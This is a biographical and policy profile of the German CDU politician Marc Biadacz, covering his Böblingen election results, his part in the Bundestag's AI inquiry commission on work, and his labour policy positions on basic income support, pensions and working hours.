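# Marc Biadacz: career, parliamentary work and digital policy

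## What did Marc Biadacz do before parliament, and how did Biadacz win Böblingen?

Marc Biadacz is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). Since October 2017 he has represented Böblingen, a constituency in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. The Bundestag's biography page, *Abgeordnetenbiografie von Marc Biadacz* (2026), lists him as the member for constituency 260 in the 21st term, which began in 2025. The CDU sits in a joint parliamentary group with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Biadacz is the joint group's spokesman on labour and social affairs and chairs its working group on those subjects. Before 2025 he sat on the labour and digital committees, according to a profile of his office on a jobs site, Politjobs' *Office of Parliamentary member Marc Biadacz, MdB*.

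### Jobs and party offices before 2017

Biadacz was born in Böblingen on 3 September 1979 and studied social and political science at the University of Stuttgart. He graduated with a Magister Artium, the degree German universities awarded in the humanities and social sciences before they adopted bachelor's and master's degrees.

His later jobs appear in a speaker's profile for Freelance Unlocked's *Politisches Panel zu Scheinselbstständigkeit und der Zukunft von Freelancing in Deutschland*, a 2024 conference panel on false self-employment. He was a project manager at Mercedes-Benz technology, an engineering-services company in the Daimler group, and chief of staff to the mayor of Sindelfingen, the town next to Böblingen. He also headed public relations at Straub & Linardatos, a Stuttgart company, and was executive vice president at Bonial International, part of the publishing group Axel Springer.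 The profile gives only one date for these jobs, his departure from Bonial in 2017, so the order of the other three is uncertain.

Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, and the official biographies have the same weakness. The Bundestag states in an editorial note that the details are based on what members report about themselves.

Bonial was the most digital of the four employers. It runs kaufDA, a website and app where shoppers browse advertising brochures from nearby supermarkets and other shops, and retailers pay to reach them. The profile doesn't describe what Biadacz did there. His job titles suggest that he came to the Bundestag from management and communications, including some time in online advertising, but they don't indicate technical training.

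Biadacz chaired the CDU's local branch in Böblingen and sat on the town council. The profile gives no years for either post. It also lists a board seat at the district's youth welfare association, teaching at the University of Stuttgart's faculty of economics and social sciences, and an advisory role since 2018 with the regional branch of the German War Graves Commission.

### The constituency and its car plant

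The constituency lies south-west of Stuttgart and had about 370,000 inhabitants in 2019. Its main towns are Sindelfingen, Böblingen and Leonberg. It covers the administrative district of Böblingen except for Steinenbronn, Waldenbuch and Weissach. Steinenbronn and Waldenbuch left the constituency for the 2005 election. The state's statistical office, Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, records that Weissach moved to the Ludwigsburg constituency for the 2017 election.

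The CDU has held the seat since 1949, except from 1972 to 1976, when the Social Democrat Hans Geiger held it. Clemens Binninger, Biadacz's predecessor, won it four times and held it from 2002 to 2017. Because of this history, a new CDU candidate started as the clear favourite in 2017.

Car making dominates the local economy. In the spring 2026 newsletter *Ein Jahr Schwarz-Rote Bundesregierung*, Biadacz calls the Mercedes-Benz plant in Sindelfingen the most important employer in the district. The newsletter puts the workforce at about 30,000 in one passage and about 31,500 in another. Mercedes-Benz has been in the town for more than 110 years and both develops and builds cars there. The plant makes the company's most expensive cars, including the S-Class and the Maybach, and series production of new top-end models was due to start in 2026. Some workers presumably commute from outside the constituency,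 but with a plant this size, local jobs depend heavily on one company.

By his own account, Biadacz's parents each worked in production at Mercedes-Benz for more than 35 years, and he took holiday jobs at the company's Sindelfingen plant as a student. When Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited the working group on labour and social affairs, Biadacz gave him a model of the Mercedes W100, a limousine built in Sindelfingen from 1964 to 1981. He sees the model as a symbol of social advancement, the idea that people who make an effort can achieve something, and he wants that idea to count for more in politics again.

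According to the same newsletter, Biadacz holds office hours on Böblingen's market square and reports from Berlin by video call on Tuesdays in sitting weeks. He also welcomed federal money for two local sports projects: 2.2 million euros for a school sports hall in Leonberg and just under 600,000 euros for an artificial pitch in Deckenpfronn. He credited joint lobbying for securing the funding. Municipalities across Germany had submitted 3,684 bids to the programme.

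### How a constituency winner gets a seat

German voters cast two votes. The first is for a constituency candidate, and the candidate with the most votes comes first, even without a majority. The second is for a party's state list and determines how many seats each party gets. Through the 2021 election, every constituency winner entered the Bundestag, even if their party had won more constituencies in a state than its second votes justified. Other parties then received extra seats to restore the balance, and the Bundestag elected in 2021 grew to 736 members. A 2023 reform fixed the size at 630 and abolished the extra seats. Each party's constituency winners in a state are now ranked by their share of the first vote, and they receive seats in that order until the party has filled the seats its second votes earned there. Any remaining winners get no constituency seat.

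### Three elections

Biadacz has won Böblingen three times, in a bad year for the CDU, a very bad year and a year of recovery. The table compares his results with Binninger's last one, which the state's returning officer recalculated for the 2017 boundaries.

| Election | CDU candidate | First votes, Böblingen | CDU first votes, whole state | CDU second votes, Böblingen | Runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
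| 2013 | Binninger | 54.2% | 51.1% | 46.8% | SPD, 23.8% | 30.4 points |
| 2017 | Biadacz | 38.8% | 39.3% | 35.4% | SPD, 19.6% | 19.2 points |
| 2021 | Biadacz | 29.7% | 29.7% | 26.1% | SPD, 21.1% | 8.6 points |
| 2025 | Biadacz | 37.3% | 36.0% | 33.2% | AfD, 17.1% | 20.2 points |

In 2017 Biadacz won Böblingen with 75,323 first votes, ahead of Jasmina Hostert of the Social Democrats (SPD) with 38,053, according to the final results in Landeswahlleiterin Baden-Württemberg's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Wahl zum Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (2017). His lead of 37,270 votes was comfortable, but the CDU's share of first votes in the constituency had fallen by 15.4 points since 2013, compared with 11.8 points across the state.

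The party's decline explains most of the fall. The CDU's second vote dropped by 11.4 points in Böblingen and by 11.3 in the state. The rest probably has two causes. The first is that the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) had no candidate in Böblingen in 2013, so its supporters had to give their first vote to someone else or to nobody. In 2017 its candidate took 11.2 per cent. The second is that Biadacz was a newcomer, while Binninger had been the sitting member for eleven years by 2013. Binninger ran 7.4 points ahead of the party's second vote that year, and Biadacz ran 3.4 points ahead in 2017.

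Before the 2021 election, Biadacz backed Markus Söder, the CSU leader, as the two parties' joint candidate for chancellor, but the nomination went to Armin Laschet of the CDU. The race in Böblingen was much closer this time. Biadacz fell to 57,504 votes and Hostert rose to 40,844, a gap of 16,660. Biadacz kept the seat because the seven in ten voters who chose someone else split their votes among several candidates. Behind Hostert, Florian Toncar of the liberal FDP won 16.6 per cent and Tobias Bacherle of the Greens 15.6 per cent.

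The main opponents were the same four people in all three elections, but their order changed in 2025. Markus Frohnmaier of the AfD more than doubled his share, from 8.3 to 17.1 per cent, and overtook Hostert by roughly 600 votes, while Toncar dropped to 6.1 per cent. Biadacz recovered to about 76,000 votes and won by 41,207, according to the federal returning officer's table of winning margins, *Erststimmenmehrheit und Erstunterlegene im Wahlkreis nach Differenz*. No other winner in Baden-Württemberg had a larger lead in votes, though three (in Esslingen, Karlsruhe-Land and Ulm) led by more percentage points.

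Probably not much of this was Biadacz's own doing. Between 2021 and 2025, the CDU's first vote rose by 7.7 points in Böblingen, somewhat more than the statewide rise of 6.3 points reported in Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23. Februar 2025* (2025). But CDU candidates usually run ahead of their party's list, and Biadacz's lead over the list has been smaller than the state average each time: 3.4 points against 4.9 in 2017, 3.6 against 4.9 in 2021, and 4.1 against 4.4 in 2025.

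This partly reflects the strength of the FDP candidate, Toncar, so it would be unfair to attribute it simply to a weak personal vote. Many FDP supporters give their first vote to the CDU candidate, who has a better chance of winning, but Toncar kept more of them than FDP candidates elsewhere did, which left fewer of their votes for the CDU. In 2021 the FDP's first vote in Böblingen was 1.5 points below its second vote, compared with 3.3 points across the state.

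Under the new rules, Biadacz's share of the first vote mattered more than his lead over Frohnmaier. The CDU came first in 35 of the state's 38 constituencies in 2025, but six of those winners got no constituency seat because the party's second votes entitled it to only 29 seats in the state. One of the six was Maximilian Mörseburg, who won Stuttgart II by 12,623 votes with 30.4 per cent of the first vote. Across Germany, the reform left 23 constituencies without a directly elected member.

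The cut-off for CDU constituency winners fell between Rhein-Neckar, where 34.4 per cent was too little, and Heilbronn, where 35.0 per cent was enough, according to the election-night figures in Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Erstimmenmehrheit in den Wahlkreisen in Baden-Württemberg* (2025). Biadacz ranked nineteenth of the 35 CDU winners, ten places above the last one to get in. The 29.7 per cent that kept him in the Bundestag in 2021 would have left Böblingen's seat empty in 2025. A good place on the party list would not have helped him either, because constituency winners took every seat the CDU had earned in the state.

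## How did artificial intelligence and digital policy enter Biadacz's work between 2017 and 2025?

Biadacz came to digital policy mostly through labour policy. In his first term he sat on the Committee on Labour and Social Affairs and on the Petitions Committee, which handles the public's requests and complaints to the Bundestag. He was also the CDU/CSU group's rapporteur on migrant workers, according to the MDWiki entry *Marc Biadacz*. A rapporteur follows a subject or bill for a parliamentary group and prepares its position.

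Neither committee dealt mainly with technology, and apart from his job at the advertising company Bonial, Biadacz had no obvious background in it. But in 2018 the labour ministry founded a think tank on digital work, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records Biadacz telling the Digital Committee that he visited the think tank that year. The AI inquiry commission also began work in 2018, and Biadacz joined the part that dealt with jobs.

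### The AI inquiry commission

An inquiry commission brings members of the Bundestag together with outside experts to study a subject and advise parliament, but it can't pass laws. The commission on AI had 19 Bundestag members and 19 experts. According to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled extracts from the final report for trade unionists, it held 94 meetings over two years, including those of its project groups. The final report came out on 28 October 2020 and ran to about 800 pages.

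The commission concentrated on learning systems that were already in use or seemed realistic within a few years. It thought AI with near-human abilities was very unlikely in the short or medium term, a forecast that now looks wrong. But the narrow focus suited practical questions, such as what a company should tell its staff before installing an AI system.

Six project groups did most of the detailed work, on the economy, the state, health, work, mobility and the media. Each wrote its own part of the report, with recommendations, and a general part covered shared topics such as data, law and ethics. The six parliamentary groups in the Bundestag each chaired one project group.

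Biadacz belonged only to the fourth project group, "AI and Work, Education, Research", which René Röspel of the SPD chaired. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists thirteen regular members for the group. Five came from the CDU/CSU side: Biadacz, his fellow members of parliament Jana Schimke and Andreas Steier, and the outside experts Susanne Dehmel and Antonio Krüger.

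Ronja Kemmer, not Biadacz, led the CDU/CSU's work in the commission. Kemmer, the member for Ulm, also chaired the project group on the economy. According to her published CV (Ronja Kemmer, 2026), she was the CDU/CSU's coordinator in the commission from September 2018 to October 2020.

### What the project group found on jobs, training and works councils

Biadacz's project group worked from October 2019 to June 2020. The Bundestag published a summary of its provisional results that September.

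AI was still rare in German companies. In 2020, 6 per cent used it or had introduced it, and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. In late 2023 Ana Dujić, the head of the labour ministry's think tank, put the share of small and medium-sized companies using AI at under 15 per cent. Her estimate was rough and excluded large companies, so the two figures can't show how much AI use grew.

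With so few users, the project group had little direct evidence about jobs, so it looked at earlier waves of automation. In those, new jobs had more than replaced the lost ones, though many people had to move into different kinds of work. The group doubted that AI would follow the same pattern, because it might replace cognitive work, which earlier machines largely had not. The country could then have sudden job losses in some occupations and a shortage of skilled workers in others.

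The group expected AI to take over some dangerous, heavy and repetitive work. It also warned that an assistance system can easily become a means of control, because software that helps employees may also limit their decisions, speed up their work and make their experience count for less. To get better evidence, the group wanted more money for research and regular monitoring of individual industries, together with employers' associations and unions.

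The group held that everyone needs basic knowledge of AI, whatever their occupation. It suggested a public learning platform to explain how the technology works, where people use it and what can go wrong. It also wanted schools, universities and vocational training to cover AI across subjects.

The most detailed recommendations concerned works councils, the bodies that employees elect to represent them in a company. German law gives works councils a right of co-determination, which means that an employer needs their agreement for certain decisions. The project group wanted employees and their representatives to take part as soon as a company sets the goals of an AI system and configures it. They should stay involved afterwards, because a learning system can change while it is in use. The group also wanted works councils to have:

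- a right to propose training and a say in it
- influence over the amount and intensity of work that results from using the system
- access to outside experts, at the expense of the employer or the state

People should keep making personnel decisions. Companies that use AI in recruitment should ensure that the system does not discriminate, and should tell applicants which data it uses, for what purpose and by what logic.

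But Sascha Stowasser, a specialist in ergonomics and work organisation, told the group in January 2020 that existing workplace safety law was sufficient. He thought only the technical rules needed updating, for instance for smart glasses and smartwatches.

The group only touched on the future of the social security system, a subject close to Biadacz's later work, because it had too little time. It suggested that another body take up the question.

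### Where the SPD, the unions and the CDU/CSU differed

The summary gives the view of the project group's majority and does not record individual votes, so it does not prove what Biadacz thought about any single recommendation. The SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the Left had six of the thirteen regular members, so if all thirteen voted, a majority needed support from the CDU/CSU or the AfD. At least some of the five members on Biadacz's side, the CDU/CSU, probably backed the text.

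In public, the two governing parties of the time stressed different things. Röspel presented the SPD as the defender of employees in the commission. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), he named co-determination, transparency and training as the means of protecting them. Andreas Steier, Biadacz's colleague in the project group, wrote about public acceptance and keeping up with other countries. In *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, he said the CDU and CSU wanted to balance opportunities and security, and that AI must serve people. He did not directly contradict Röspel, but he put much less weight on the rights of works councils.

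The final report has 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them, so agreement in the commission was clearly limited. Lothar Schröder, a former board member of the services union ver.di and one of the commission's experts, compared the result with 21 of the union's demands. He found that the commission had adopted 15, including early involvement of employees and support for works councils, and had rejected or ignored two: state-funded part-time leave for training and protection for whistleblowers.

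Schröder counted the other four as partly met:

- a legal right to lifelong training
- a separate data protection law for employees
- a fair distribution of work
- stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform companies

These ratings are one union representative's judgement of a report he helped to write. They measure how far the commission agreed with ver.di but don't show which members resisted, so the six shortfalls can't simply be counted as CDU/CSU objections. Still, most of the demands behind them would have created new legal claims or new costs for employers or the state. The separate data protection law still did not exist in May 2024, when the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) asked the Digital Committee for it again.

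### Two committees in opposition

After the 2021 election, the CDU/CSU went into opposition. Biadacz stayed on the labour committee and also became a full member of the Digital Committee. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) lists him as a full member on 26 September 2022, and he was still one of the CDU/CSU's nine full members on the committee in May 2024.

His exact position on the labour committee is less certain. Politjobs lists him as "chairman" of the CDU/CSU group there, which is probably a translation of *Obmann*, the coordinator who organises a parliamentary group's work in a committee. The title is plausible but unconfirmed, since the listing is undated and doesn't say when he held the post. Ronja Kemmer was again the group's coordinator on the Digital Committee, from December 2021 to February 2025.

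The CDU/CSU group set out its general position on AI on 4 July 2023 in a six-page paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft* (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, 2023). The group called AI a key technology of the century, with enormous potential for the economy, society and the environment, and wanted Germany to strengthen its technical sovereignty, meaning its ability to develop and run such systems itself. Because the whole group adopted the paper, it shows their agreed position but not what Biadacz contributed to it.

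Two motions in the Bundestag took the same position. One dealt with the EU AI Act. The other had almost the same title as the position paper and went to the research committee. Biadacz sat on the labour and digital committees, which were among those advising on it, but the CDU/CSU's rapporteur for the motion was Thomas Jarzombek, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024).

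### The session of 15 November 2023

The CDU/CSU divided up the subject, as one afternoon in the Digital Committee illustrates. The committee first discussed the group's motion on the AI Act together with the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted two weeks earlier. It then turned to the labour ministry's think tank.

The government's representatives reported that digital ministers from 28 countries had attended the summit and that an international panel of experts would follow, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Germany had nominated Antonio Krüger, who had sat in the same project group as Biadacz. The ministries welcomed the summit but thought it had focused too much on risks, and had pressed for more attention to the benefits of AI. They had no plans for a German AI safety institute like those Britain and the United States had announced.

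Reinhard Brandl presented the motion for the CDU/CSU. It proposed positions for Germany to take while the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Brandl's main worry was dependence on foreign suppliers. By his figures, 73 per cent of large AI models came from the United States, 15 per cent from China and very few from Europe. He thought asking how Europe could produce more models was more useful than asking how it should regulate the few it had.

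The other groups objected for different reasons. Tabea Rößner of the Greens, who chaired the committee, found the motion inconsistent because it called for uniform enforcement across Europe but opposed a European authority to carry it out. The SPD thought it didn't go far enough. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP agreed that Europe must not fall behind but thought the motion lacked attention to civil rights.

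Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left raised the most important point for labour policy when she criticised the CDU/CSU for wanting to take systems that place job advertisements out of the AI Act's high-risk class. This class carries the Act's strictest duties for permitted uses. She argued that such systems already showed risks of discrimination in practice. Biadacz's old project group had also seen a risk of discrimination in recruitment software, although its summary didn't settle how the law should classify such tools.

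The committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The three governing parties and the Left voted for rejection, the CDU/CSU voted against it and the AfD abstained. Biadacz didn't speak in this part of the session. Brandl and Catarina dos Santos-Wintz spoke for the CDU/CSU. Tobias Bacherle, the Green who had run against Biadacz in Böblingen, asked the government about the summit.

Biadacz's turn came with the think tank, after Dujić had described its work. Since September, the think tank had been running KI-Studios, a programme that introduced employees and works councils to AI at fixed sites and in a vehicle that visited companies. The first site was in Munich, and a second was due to open in January in Stuttgart, close to Biadacz's constituency. The ministry hoped to reach about 2,300 companies by the end of 2024.

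Dujić's department was also preparing the employee data protection law with the interior ministry. In Brussels it was defending a clause in the AI Act that would let member states keep or make their own rules to protect workers. She was more confident about jobs than the project group had been in 2020. She expected many occupations to change, but the total number of jobs to rise.

Biadacz recalled his visit in 2018 and said that the department had been dissolved in 2022 and then set up again. He asked what had changed since then and what its concrete tasks were. Dujić corrected him, saying that nobody had dissolved it and that the minister had turned the think tank into a full department that could draft laws.

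Biadacz said it all sounded like "a big *Wasserkopf*", a German term for a bloated bureaucracy, and he hoped the department still worked in an "agile and digital" way. Dujić replied that it had only three teams, which shared one large room, and invited the committee to visit. Biadacz said the members would be glad to accept.

Biadacz didn't mention AI in the exchange. He asked whether a ministry department was lean enough to produce results, a common line of attack for an opposition politician. Each group had only three minutes, so we can infer little from his questions about what else interested him. We can learn more from the CDU/CSU's choice of speaker, since it relied on others for the AI Act but called on Biadacz, who also sat on the labour committee, when the subject moved to digital work.

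### The AI hearing of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the Digital Committee heard outside experts on how much freedom Germany had in applying the AI Act. Biadacz didn't speak, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) names him only in its list of members, as a full member of the committee. The minutes don't record attendance, so it isn't clear whether he was there.

Much of the hearing dealt with which authority should supervise AI. Several experts favoured a central federal body, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, came up most often.

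Oliver Suchy of the DGB was the important witness for Biadacz's field. The final AI Act contained the clause on workers' protection that Dujić's department had fought for, and Suchy wanted Germany to use it. He asked for a compulsory assessment of how an AI system would affect employees before a company introduced it. He said works councils were often involved only after the company had made its decisions, which was too late with learning systems. He therefore wanted co-determination to start earlier and continue as the systems changed, much as the project group had recommended in 2020. Kilian Groß of the European Commission confirmed that member states could set stricter rules for AI in the workplace, provided they regulated how employers used a product and didn't restrict its sale.

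Armand Zorn of the SPD asked for details of Suchy's proposals. Ronja Kemmer, who asked all the CDU/CSU's questions, asked two other experts about product testing, test environments for companies, the choice of supervisory authority and the shortage of qualified staff. She also remarked that the planned structure made even specialists dizzy. Each group had five minutes per round, so it was natural for the CDU/CSU to leave the questioning to its coordinator, but this meant it didn't discuss works councils with the union's expert.

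Biadacz's other committee work stayed closer to his first task in parliament. In January 2025, shortly before the election, he was the CDU/CSU's rapporteur in the labour committee for an AfD motion on immigration and the welfare system, according to a Bundestag agenda.

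## What has Biadacz done as labour spokesman since 2025, and where does AI come in?

After the 2025 election, the CDU/CSU returned to government in a coalition with the SPD, and Biadacz became the group's labour spokesman that year. The labour ministry went to Bärbel Bas, who also co-leads the SPD, so most of the bills Biadacz has to defend come from a ministry run by the SPD.

### A CDU spokesman and an SPD minister

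As spokesman, Biadacz chairs the working group in which the CDU/CSU's labour specialists agree on a position. He presents that position in public and negotiates with the SPD when parliament changes a bill. In opposition he could mock the ministry's think tank as bloated, but now he needs the ministry's bills to pass and has to show CDU voters which parts his party secured.

The group re-elected Biadacz in spring 2026, with 97.34 per cent of the vote according to his May newsletter. He described the job as teamwork and said he worked closely with Carsten Linnemann, a deputy chairman of the group.

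Biadacz still sits on the labour committee. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 19. Sitzung* (2026) lists him among the full members who took part in the committee's hearing on basic income support on 23 February 2026. It is less clear whether he kept his seat on the Digital Committee, which is now also responsible for modernising the state. Politjobs puts his membership in the past but says he continues to focus on digitalisation. The profile also puts his labour committee post in the past, although he is still a member, so it doesn't establish whether he left the Digital Committee.

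Relations between the coalition partners have been uneven. In May 2026 Biadacz wrote that the parties needed to unite for the coming reforms. The coalition had just decided to prepare large reform packages on tax, the labour market, pensions and bureaucracy instead of reforming step by step, and Merz had invited employers and employees' representatives to talks in early June. By September Christian von Stetten, another CDU member of the Bundestag, was saying that Bas was no longer acceptable as a minister, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *CDU-Mann von Stetten* (2026). His criticism is not evidence of Biadacz's own view of her.

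### The new basic income support

The largest reform Biadacz has argued for is the *Neue Grundsicherung*, the basic income support for people who can work but have no job or earn too little. It replaces the *Bürgergeld*, which the previous government introduced in 2023. The Bundestag passed the law on 5 March 2026 and almost all of it took effect on 1 July, according to the labour ministry's *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2026).

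The law renames the benefit, but its other changes matter more. *Übersicht* (Steffen, 2026) explains that recipients who can work must now take on as much work as they need to stop depending on the benefit. The law also strengthens the rule that finding someone a job comes first, according to the budget committee's report, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses (8. Ausschuss) gemäß § 96 der Geschäftsordnung* (Bury, Schielke-Ziesing and colleagues, 2026). The savings recipients may keep depend on their age, and a cap on housing costs applies from the start.

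The law also increases support. Jobcentres, the local offices that pay the benefit and help people find work, are to make every recipient a personal offer of advice, help or job placement. According to the labour committee's report for the Bundestag, subsidised jobs should become easier to get for people who have trouble finding work. The law makes more use of an arrangement that turns money saved on benefits into wage subsidies.

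In the newsletters, Biadacz argues that people who can work should work and people who need help should get it, which he calls a matter of fairness. In March, after an interview with the radio station NDR Info, he wrote in *Mutige Reformen, um Deutschland nach vorne zu bringen!* that the main aim was to get people back into work faster. Jobcentres would help from the first day, and recipients could no longer treat cooperation as voluntary.

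The Greens made the most substantial objection. In a counter-motion published by the Bundestag, they argued that people stay in work only if jobcentres have enough staff to advise them and enough money to retrain them. This support would bring in more skilled workers and reduce welfare spending in the long run. Retraining someone costs more at first than placing them in the first available job, but it may keep them from returning to the jobcentre a few months later.

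Biadacz replies that the law both makes demands and offers support, and the personal offers and subsidised jobs partly bear this out. But they don't fully answer the Greens' question of which should come first when someone could either take a job quickly or do a longer course. The law tends to favour the job. Whether that works better will depend on how long people stay employed, and the new rules haven't been in force long enough to show this.

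The employers' federation BDA wanted a stricter law. It welcomed the more binding version of the cooperation plan, in which recipients and jobcentres agree on the steps towards a job. But it said in its *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf eines Dreizehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch* (2026) that the plan should warn recipients of the legal consequences from the outset. Under the bill, the jobcentre could issue a formal order only after someone had failed to keep to the plan.

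The SPD's Annika Klose wrote in *Zum Gesetz zur Grundsicherung (SGB II)* that the law had been a difficult compromise for her party, with concessions to the CDU/CSU dating back to the coalition talks. She also credited the two parliamentary groups with adding safeguards for people in need while the bill was in parliament. So the CDU/CSU got much of what it wanted, but party leaders made the main decisions, and it isn't possible to say which details Biadacz negotiated.

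He wants to go further. In January, when a government commission on welfare reform was about to report, he called for the first measures to take effect that year, according to Ground News' *Reform of the Welfare State*, which summarises a report by the broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. In March he added that recipients with a job should keep more of what they earn. Their benefit currently shrinks as their wages rise, so working extra hours can bring in very little.

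### Tax-free earnings for pensioners

Since January 2026, the *Aktivrente* has allowed employees past the standard retirement age to earn up to 2,000 euros a month free of income tax. It is meant to keep experienced people in work while the population ages and many companies are short of staff.

Biadacz presents it as part of a larger pension package. The coalition has also replaced the *Riester-Rente*, an older form of subsidised private pension, and plans for the state to start savings accounts for young people. He argues that Germans can no longer rely on the state pension alone.

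Lisa Paus of the Greens attacked the tax break in the Bundestag in October 2025 (*Stenografischer Bericht, 35. Sitzung*, 2025). By her figures, it would cost more than 800 million euros and go mainly to 170,000 older men, most of them on good incomes. That comes to roughly 4,700 euros each. She said women would be even more certain than before to do the unpaid work of caring for relatives.

Her point about income holds because German income tax rates rise with income, so an exemption is worth more to a well-paid engineer than to a part-time cleaner, who may owe little tax anyway. Supporters can reply that the measure is meant to produce more work, not to even out incomes. That reply holds only if enough pensioners take jobs they would otherwise have turned down. If most of them would have worked anyway, the state is giving up revenue for little extra work. Biadacz lists the *Aktivrente* among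 the coalition's achievements, but he doesn't address this objection in either of his spring newsletters.

### A weekly limit on working hours

Biadacz has been more involved in the debate about working time. German law limits the normal working day to eight hours. Employers can extend it to ten if the average over six months is no more than eight. The coalition wants to replace the daily limit with a weekly one, so that people could work longer on some days and less on others.

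On 17 October 2025 the Bundestag debated a motion by the Left to keep the eight-hour day, cap the week at 40 hours and make employers record working time. Biadacz, who wasn't a scheduled speaker, questioned Anne Zerr in a brief intervention from the floor after she had presented the Left's case.

He said the unions had won a great deal for his parents at Mercedes-Benz, but that it had mattered just as much that employers could create jobs. He argued that a weekly limit would let employers, employees and unions agree on more flexible hours. He asked Zerr whether she cared about keeping jobs in production and in research and development, and invited her to support the change. While he was speaking, Ines Schwerdtner of the Left called out that he spoke only for the employers.

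Zerr answered that making everyone work longer does not save jobs. She said the flexibility would be for employers, who could make people work up to 13 hours a day without giving them a say. Her figure presumably comes from the rule that workers must have eleven hours' rest between shifts, which leaves 13 hours in the day, including breaks. She had warned earlier that tired people make mistakes and have more accidents.

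Biadacz and Zerr were arguing about who decides whether employees work a longer day. Biadacz's description of a bargain between partners is plausible if a longer day requires a collective agreement or the works council's consent, but Zerr is right that many employees will have little choice if an employer can order it alone. Biadacz spoke of a chance for all the bargaining partners but didn't say whether a longer day would require their agreement.

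They also disagree about the effect on families. In March 2026 Biadacz wrote that a weekly limit would make it easier to combine a job with family life and could bring more people into the labour market. Paus thought fewer women would have paid work, because more of the childcare and housework would fall to them. Both effects are possible, since a weekly limit would help a parent who can choose to work longer on Tuesday and take Friday off, but hurt one whose partner has to stay late at short notice.

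The SPD's doubts matter more than the Left's, because the change can't pass without SPD votes. Bernd Rützel, speaking for the SPD in the debate, pointed out that full-time employees already worked 41.4 hours a week on average and that ten-hour days were already legal. He warned the coalition against picking only the parts of European law that suited one side. German law, for example, allows much more time than the European directive for offsetting long days with shorter ones. The government's talks with employers and unions had ended two days before the debate. Biadacz was still arguing for the change in March 2026, and by May the coalition had moved the labour market, among other subjects, into its large reform packages.

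### Disability equality

In spring 2026 Biadacz also spoke in the first debate on a reform of the disability equality law. The bill would entitle people with disabilities to reasonable adjustments in everyday life, meaning changes that meet one person's needs without placing an excessive burden on whoever makes them. A federal office would advise companies on how to do this. The bill also provides for a national centre for German Sign Language and for *Leichte Sprache*, a simplified form of German for people who have difficulty reading.

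The weakest point of the government's bill is the timetable. The federal government would have until 2045 to make its existing buildings accessible. Biadacz called for much faster progress by 2035, but he did not promise that all the work would be complete by then, and he doesn't discuss the cost in his newsletter. For companies, he stressed practical solutions. The 2035 date is a rare case in which he publicly asked for more than the bill offered.

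### Where AI comes in

Little of this concerns AI. Neither the March nor the May newsletter has an item on it. When the group's executive met in April, Biadacz reported on companies that presented ideas in quantum computing and nuclear fusion. This suggests that he hasn't made AI a priority, though two newsletters and one intervention are too small a part of what a spokesman says in a year and a half to prove that he has ignored it.

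In March 2026 Biadacz had a good opportunity to talk about AI when he discussed labour market policy "in times of transformation" with Ricarda Lang of the Greens. They spoke at a conference on work held by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. AI may well have come up on stage, but in his account of the event Biadacz wrote about the weekly limit on working hours.

His clearest statement on digital policy in this period concerns immigration. The coalition is planning a "Work and Stay" agency, which would bring the procedures for skilled workers from abroad together and put them online. Biadacz supports it because he wants companies to fill jobs faster. Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, described the agency to the Bundestag as a platform and included it in the government's plan to modernise the state, which also provides for AI in public services. The CDU/CSU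 group divided up the work much as it had in opposition. Ronja Kemmer, Hansjörg Durz and Ralph Brinkhaus spoke on that plan, and Biadacz made his comment on working time in the next debate that same morning.

The basic income law also provides for jobcentres to digitalise and automate some of their procedures and to test new technology. This could include AI, for instance to sort applications, but the law does not specify this. In his newsletters, Biadacz defends the law's demands on recipients and its support for them, but does not mention the digital provisions.

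The Bundestag scheduled a debate and vote for 11 June 2026 on the government's bill to apply the EU AI Act in Germany (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). Whether Biadacz spoke is unconfirmed. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, a Green motion published by the Bundestag with Lang among the signatories, called for Europe to become a centre of AI and for the technology to contribute to good working conditions as well as growth.

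The AfD asked the question closest to Biadacz's own field. On 30 July, Huy, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked the government in *Auswirkungen Künstlicher Intelligenz auf den Arbeitsmarkteinstieg* how AI was affecting people at the start of their careers. They pointed to early signs in Germany that AI was already changing the tasks companies usually give to beginners.

The government gave an answer on AI and the labour market in August, probably in reply to these questions. According to the Bundestag's *Folgen von KI für den Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), the government said the effects of AI were hard to separate from those of the weak economy, an ageing population, the move away from fossil fuels and digitalisation in general. This caution about the statistics is reasonable, but it is of limited use to someone deciding on labour policy. A jobcentre must choose between a quick placement and a retraining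 course for an applicant whether or not anyone can prove that AI caused the job loss.
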